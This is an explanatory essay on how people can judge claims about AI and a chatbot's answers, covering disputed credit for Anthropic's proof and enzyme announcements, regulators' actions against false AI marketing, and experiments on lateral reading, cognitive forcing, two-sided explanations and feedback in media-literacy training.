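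The checks settled whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not how much of the work Claude did. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge describes guiding the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The claim that AI helped prove the hypothesis is well supported, but saying AI proved it alone contradicts Alpöge's account.

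### A discovery with disputed credit

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20. In one of those 20 systems, a known enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria sat beside a long series of evenly spaced repeats. Human scientists then showed that the repeats are copied into separate RNA molecules during an infection.

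The pattern is real, and Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work "genuinely intriguing". But nobody knows what the system does. There is no evidence that it edits genes, although Anthropic's chief executive had said it could turn out to be a new way to do so. Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does.

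Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had already found the same pattern. He had kept drafts of the work in a private Claude account and wondered whether Anthropic had learned from them. The company denies this. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's description understates how much people guided the search. Outsiders cannot yet compare his unpublished work with Anthropic's.

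The question about human guidance was a good one even without Mestre's claim. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report on the work by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, says that records of Claude's sessions show it noticing the repeats by reading the DNA directly. That is useful evidence about who spotted the pattern in Anthropic's search. But the researchers had chosen which family of enzymes to search. All six work for Anthropic, and the biologist Ilya Finkelstein pointed out that four of them are senior molecular biologists. A company without such experts might not get the same result from the same model.

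### Which checks separate the two cases?

Both announcements came from the same company and sounded extraordinary, so a gut reaction to the company or to the size of the claim would not distinguish them. It is more useful to split each announcement into separate claims and ask what could show that each claim is wrong.

| Claim | What could test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct | Independent proof checkers | It passed |
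| Claude supplied a crucial step in the proof | Records of the work | Alpöge's account |
| The repeats exist and the virus uses them | DNA sequences and lab tests | Anthropic's tests support this |
| Nobody had noticed the repeats before | Dated earlier work | Mestre disputes it |
| Claude needed only high-level direction | Prompts and full session records | Anthropic's account, which Mestre doubts |
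| The system could edit genes | Further lab tests | None |

The proof was easy to accept because people with no stake in Anthropic could repeat the test using an existing standard. Claims about being first or working alone have no such test. They depend on records that perhaps only the company or its rival has.

Most people can't run a proof checker or interpret viral DNA, but they can find out whether someone independent has done so and exactly what that person confirmed. This depends more on trusting the right people than on intuition, and sometimes it leaves a question open. For example, a reader could reasonably accept that Claude noticed an unusual pattern but remain undecided about who saw it first.

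### False advertising about AI

Regulators have acted against companies that make false claims about AI. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text. Workado had promoted it for many kinds of writing, but the underlying model was built for academic text.

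A figure of 98% doesn't feel odd, so a reader relying on instinct would have had little reason to question it. A reader who asked Bender and Hanna's question about whether the evaluation resembles the real task would have found the problem, provided the company answered honestly.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The same year, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI, rather than about how well it worked.

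These cases show that false AI marketing is common enough to worry about. They don't show what share of AI advertising is false, because regulators only pursue companies they suspect. The cases can also leave people with outdated beliefs. Someone who learned from the Workado case that software can't detect AI text would be wrong by late 2026, given how well Gemini 4 Carbon did in the tests by Desai and colleagues.

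### Has anyone tested the skeptics' advice?

No known experiment has tested whether skeptical books, such as *AI Snake Oil* and *The AI Con*, or skeptical talks or campaigns make people judge more accurately what AI can do. Tully and colleagues linked AI literacy to lower enthusiasm for AI, but not to more accurate judgments of what it can do.

Such books might help readers separate good claims from bad ones by giving them questions to ask about testing. But after reading about one failure after another, readers might simply come to expect failure, especially if they remember the stories better than the questions. Reading mostly about AI products that don't work could also make people overconfident, as seeing mostly false headlines did in the experiments by Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian.

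Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to read a chapter from one of these books, a company's promotional material, or something unrelated. Everyone would then judge claims about AI that are already known to be true or false. The true claims should include some that sound absurd, such as the proof, and the false ones should include some that sound ordinary, such as the 98% detector. Each claim would need a date, because "AI cannot do this" may be true one year and false the next. Repeating the test a year later with new claims would show whether readers had learned how to judge AI or had only memorized what it used to get wrong.

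## What helps people reject errors and keep accurate answers?

People seem to do best when they check a claim against outside evidence. In one large experiment, teaching people to do this lowered belief in false news and raised belief in true news. Advice to be suspicious rarely does both. But the gains from short lessons are small and may not last two weeks. Making people think before they see an AI system's answer also reduces over-reliance, but it can lead them to miss some correct answers.

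### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means leaving a web page to find out what others say about its source. Professional fact-checkers do this, and may start with Wikipedia. A reader who stays on the page can judge only its wording and design, which a dishonest publisher controls.

The preprint *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* comes closest to directly comparing checking outside sources with looking for oddities. In an online experiment with 1,336 people, some learned to look for cues in the content itself, such as unusual formatting, and others learned to consult outside sources. The first group became more skeptical of both true and false news, while the second believed more of the true news and less of the false.

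Longer lessons have also worked in a classroom. In one civics course, 136 students had lessons in lateral reading and 94 had the usual teaching. Afterward, the students who had those lessons were more likely to look up sources and to judge correctly whether information was trustworthy. Everyone in a class section had the same type of teaching, so differences between the sections may explain part of the gain.

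Results from the general public are weaker. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a randomized trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. One group learned lateral reading to judge news outlets, and another learned to search for evidence about specific claims. Both lessons improved discernment slightly, although some of the effects could be due to chance. Two weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the trained groups and the control group. The lessons may not have worn off, since all the groups had improved by then, and the control group may have learned from taking the test.

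On average, the lesson on lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy outlets, the lesson on searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones, and neither backfired.

People also have to remember to use the method. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article for librarians, argues that lateral reading can work but depends on willpower at the moment someone sees a claim. It suggests that people rearrange what they see online so that better information reaches them. That could help with a news feed but won't help much with a chatbot, which writes a new answer each time.

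A chatbot's answer also has no publisher whose reputation people can look up, so they have to find a source first. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect answers more, while clickable sources made them more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But chatbots sometimes invent sources, so a link helps only if the reader opens it and finds the claim there.

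In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who opened more websites were no more accurate than those who opened fewer, probably because the websites disagreed. Lateral reading should help most when websites disagree, because it helps people decide which one to believe.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Designers can also build a pause into the AI system that interrupts quick reactions and prompts analytic thinking. Researchers call this kind of design a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose in those fields.

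*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test with AI. It showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly for 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while they saw a message that the AI was processing the image. The analysis covered 199 people.

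| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

(The third row is calculated from the second and fourth.)

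All three forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, by about the same amount. But they did not reliably improve overall accuracy, apparently because people also rejected a few more correct suggestions. Applying the standard formula to these figures gives a rise from about 0.2 to 0.5 in d′, a measure of how well people told correct suggestions from wrong ones, so people probably did not simply become more distrustful of every suggestion.

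Whether such a design helps overall depends on how accurate the AI is. It gained people 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and cost them about 5 when it was right, so the two balance when

$$0.05\,p = 0.19\,(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p \approx 0.79$$

These designs would have lowered overall accuracy if the AI had been right more than about 79% of the time. The threshold is rough because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance.

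The designs also have drawbacks for users. People rated the system as more complex when it used a forcing design (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). If each answer took an extra 30 seconds, someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would wait an extra ten minutes a day. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that follows its users' preferences might remove the most useful ones.

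Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing designs may mostly help people who enjoy thinking hard, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the rate of choosing the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% among these people and from 9% to 26% among everyone else, nearly as large a gain. Only the first group clearly improved at the harder task of choosing both the right ingredient and its best replacement.

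Later tests have been less encouraging. In the experiment with logic questions and jars of beans, Bo and colleagues gave one group GPT-4o's reasoning without its final answer, so people had to work out what it was recommending. On the logic questions, this group followed wrong advice 37% of the time instead of 56%, and correct advice 58% instead of 66%. That would raise d′ from 0.26 to about 0.53, but the study's own measure of appropriate reliance did not improve reliably.

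With the jars, people became less trusting of helpful and unhelpful advice alike. The share who moved their estimate toward the advice fell from 91% to 67% when it was helpful and from 85% to 57% when it was unhelpful. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, and rated it as less helpful. Everyone in this experiment answered alone before seeing any advice, which is a kind of forcing, so the experiment tested only the effect of hiding the answer.

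Research on cognitive forcing is mixed. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists it among the methods that improve appropriate reliance. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made people more inclined to accept a machine's suggestions, and mentions that doctors can tire of constant alerts. It therefore seems sensible to save forced pauses for decisions where an error would be serious.

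### Reasons for and against an answer

Most chatbots explain why their answer is right. Palod and colleagues tested the effect of also showing people the case against the answer. They used the science and math problems described earlier, which few participants could solve, and assigned 25 people to each kind of explanation.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
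|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasons for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasons for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

(The last two columns apply the standard formulas to the percentages. A negative c means a lean toward accepting.)

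Seeing reasons for and against an answer helped people accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones, without changing their general willingness to accept answers. Palod and colleagues say that this was the only condition to improve both, but in their own figures the summary did too, by smaller amounts. The full reasoning raised d′, a measure of how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones, just as much, but it also made people more willing to accept answers in general.

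These differences could easily be due to chance. Each group made only about 200 judgments. If we treat those as independent, the gain in d′ from reasons for and against is 0.38, with a standard error of about 0.26.

The two-sided explanation does better than the full reasoning when a chatbot's errors are common or especially harmful, but it isn't the best choice for every chatbot. If 90% of the answers were correct, people who saw both sides would make about 34 mistakes per 100 answers, compared with 28 for those who saw the full reasoning.

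What the reader already knows may also matter. Among people who said they might solve a problem with more time, 64% of judgments were right with reasons for and against, compared with 47% with no explanation. Among those who said they already knew the answer, 62% were right with the reasons and 80% with no explanation. These subgroups were small, but it makes sense that someone who knows the answer gains little from a clever argument against it.

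Anyone can ask a chatbot for the strongest case against its answer, but nobody in this experiment did so, since a separate model wrote the arguments. A chatbot can also argue against a correct answer, so an objection doesn't show that the answer is wrong. Objections are useful when they give the reader something to check. This fits a finding from five studies with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* summarizes, that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

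### Telling people where a system fails

A warning about a chatbot's particular weaknesses can show people which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and 8 of those errors are among 20 answers of a known type. Someone who checks those 20 could catch 8 errors, while someone who checks 20 at random would catch 2 on average.

There is little evidence that this works for people using chatbots. Chiang and Yin's text about unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance, but they tested it with an older kind of AI system. No known trial has given people a list of a chatbot's typical errors and then measured how many correct and wrong answers they accepted. People do seem to need the help, because they predicted models' failures poorly in research by Vafa and colleagues.

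Bo and colleagues marked words in red when GPT-4o had assigned them a low probability. On the logic questions, people followed less of the wrong advice (38% instead of 56%), but they also seemed to follow less of the correct advice (52% instead of 66%). People also found the advice less accurate and less helpful. One problem is that the red marks did not reliably point to errors, because a word can have a low probability when the fact is correct but could be worded in several ways.

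Kalai and colleagues' work suggests a more useful piece of advice, which is to be careful with arbitrary details that rarely appear in print, such as an obscure person's birthday. People could follow this advice, but it needs testing and would need updating as models change.

### Messages that also promote trust

Media literacy tips usually tell people what to doubt. *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment* (Altay, De Angelis and Hoes, 2024) also tested tips that encourage trust in reliable news. The 3,919 American participants included groups who read skeptical tips, trusting tips or a mix of both. All three kinds improved discernment, and the trusting tips made people accept and share more true news.

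At least one set of tips probably improved people's ability to tell true news from false, because the gap between true and false news widened in both groups. If the tips had only made one group more trusting and the other more suspicious, we would expect the gap to widen in one group and narrow in the other.

Altay and colleagues also varied how much of the news was true. The purely skeptical and purely trusting tips worked best when half of the news was true, while the mixed tips worked best when 75% was, the most realistic share they tested. People designing a campaign could therefore choose the wrong message if they relied only on experiments with equal numbers of true and false items.

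*Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions*, an experiment in the Netherlands and Belgium, also supports combining messages about fake news with messages about reliable news. Either type of message, or both together, made people more resistant to misinformation without causing a general fall in trust in accurate news.

But balanced messages don't always help. In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) gave Americans either an ordinary warning about misinformation or a message that most regular news can be trusted, with tips for recognizing trustworthy news. A control group read about the restoration of a Rembrandt painting. All 1,105 participants then judged 16 headlines as true or false, or said they were unsure. Neither kind of message clearly changed belief in true headlines, belief in false ones, or overall accuracy.

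The researchers then ran an unplanned analysis of whether the effects depended on people's trust in the media. In their model, a general warning lowered belief in true headlines by only about 0.2 points, on a scale from −8 to 8, for someone with the average media trust score of 3.62. The 1.26-point drop they report applies to someone with a score of zero. A general warning may do more harm among people who distrust the media, but another experiment would have to confirm this.

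The balanced message may have failed because the headlines were obscure. For 9 of the 16 headlines, at least 40% of people said they didn't know whether the claim was true. People can't work out how many journalists died in Mexico in 2020, for example, from a reassurance that most news is reliable.

### Adding feedback to inoculation games

The makers of *Bad News* have tried to fix the game's tendency to make players suspicious of everything. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added a short exercise to the end of the game. Players rated posts and learned whether each was real and whether they had judged it correctly. In the first experiment, they also had to say which manipulation technique, if any, the post used.

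The supplement to *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment for Gamified Misinformation Interventions* gives the average reliability ratings from 191 people in the first experiment, on a scale from 1 (very unreliable) to 7 (very reliable).

| Group | Type of post | Before the game | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | False | 3.29 | 3.09 |
| Game only | Real | 5.77 | 5.63 |
| Game and feedback | False | 3.41 | 2.71 |
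| Game and feedback | Real | 5.94 | 5.97 |

The gap between real and false posts grew by 0.73 points with feedback and by 0.06 without it. Players had not received feedback on these particular posts, so they can't have just memorized the answers. In a second randomized experiment, with about 300 people, the gap grew by 0.56 to 0.84 points in the three feedback groups and by 0.22 in the group that only played the game.

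Leder and colleagues then added feedback to the public versions of two games. Among *Bad News* players who received no feedback, the average rating of real news fell from 5.37 to 5.11. With feedback, it rose from 5.33 to 5.50. A signal detection analysis also confirmed the improvement. Because the researchers could not assign these players at random, they compared people who played at different times, but the result agrees with the randomized experiments.

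Feedback probably helps because it corrects people both when they believe something false and when they reject something true. Players who call a real post fake, for example, learn that they were too suspicious. Feedback also helped Czech readers recognize AI-written text, and chatbot users became more selective when they received feedback and a bonus. However, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments and found no significant effect of feedback, so the benefit may depend on the exercise. The games also teach people to recognize manipulation, which would not help them catch a chatbot's factual error about a date or a dose.

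### Using a gut feeling as a reason to check

These findings suggest a procedure in which a gut feeling can start a check but never decides the result. Consider a parent who asks a chatbot how much liquid medicine to give a child with a fever. The figures here are invented and do not describe any real medicine. The leaflet allows 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the child weighs 12 kilograms, and the bottle contains 24 milligrams per milliliter. The correct amount is

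$$\frac{10 \times 12}{24} = 5 \text{ ml}$$

The chatbot assumes a bottle half as strong and answers 10 ml, which is twice the correct dose.

| Step | What the parent does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask what a mistake would cost | Decides to check any dose, because a wrong one could harm the child | Inference |
| 2. Write down what you know before reading the answer | Notes the child's weight and the strength on the bottle | Researchers have tested answering first, with mixed results, but not taking notes |
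| 3. Treat unease as a reason to check | If 10 ml seems like a lot, looks into it | Mostly inference |
| 4. Check outside the chat | Reads the leaflet or calls a pharmacist | Tested with news, but not with doses |
| 5. Let the outside source decide | Gives the dose only if the leaflet or pharmacist confirms it | Inference |
| 6. Notice whether the feeling was right | Remembers that the chatbot got the strength wrong | Researchers have tested feedback, but not people keeping track themselves |

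The procedure matters most when nothing feels wrong. Both 5 ml and 10 ml sound like ordinary amounts of medicine, so a parent who waits for a feeling of unease may never check. In this procedure, the parent decides at step 1 to check any dose, and then finds the mistake by reading the leaflet or asking the pharmacist. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure would be a poor substitute, because it could repeat its assumption about the bottle.

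A rough rule shows when a check is worth the trouble. If a check reliably catches errors, it pays when

$$\text{chance of an error} \times \text{harm from the error} > \text{cost of checking}$$

Suppose the chatbot gets one such answer in 100 wrong, and a call to the pharmacist takes five minutes. The call is worthwhile if a wrong dose would be worse than losing 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. For a child's medicine it clearly would be, even though the answer is 99% likely to be correct. A five-minute check of a restaurant tip with the same error rate would not be worthwhile, because a mistake would do much less harm.

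Unease matters because it can raise the estimated chance of an error. If it makes the parent's estimate five times as high, the call is worth making to avoid a harm equal to just 100 minutes. A children's nurse should give the feeling more weight than a first-time parent should, but both should still check.

The feeling can also be a false alarm. Suppose the chatbot correctly answers 5 ml, but the parent remembers giving an older child 10 ml and thinks 5 ml can't be enough. A parent who followed the Dutch rhyme would reject the answer and might give too much. At step 5, the parent finds the same 5 ml dose in the leaflet and accepts the answer even though it still feels wrong. Without this step, the procedure could easily lead people to distrust every answer. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that even a lesson designed for health news made American adults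 more skeptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

If the parent can't find or understand the leaflet, the safe course is to ask a pharmacist or doctor before giving the medicine. If the child has already had too much, the parent should skip the steps and call a poison center or the emergency services immediately.

No known experiment has tested the six steps together. Step 4 is probably the hardest to keep up, since Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people with limited time and attention may rely on a model's answer without checking it properly. Deciding in advance to check every dose should make this easier for a tired parent at three in the morning, who then doesn't have to judge whether the answer seems suspicious.
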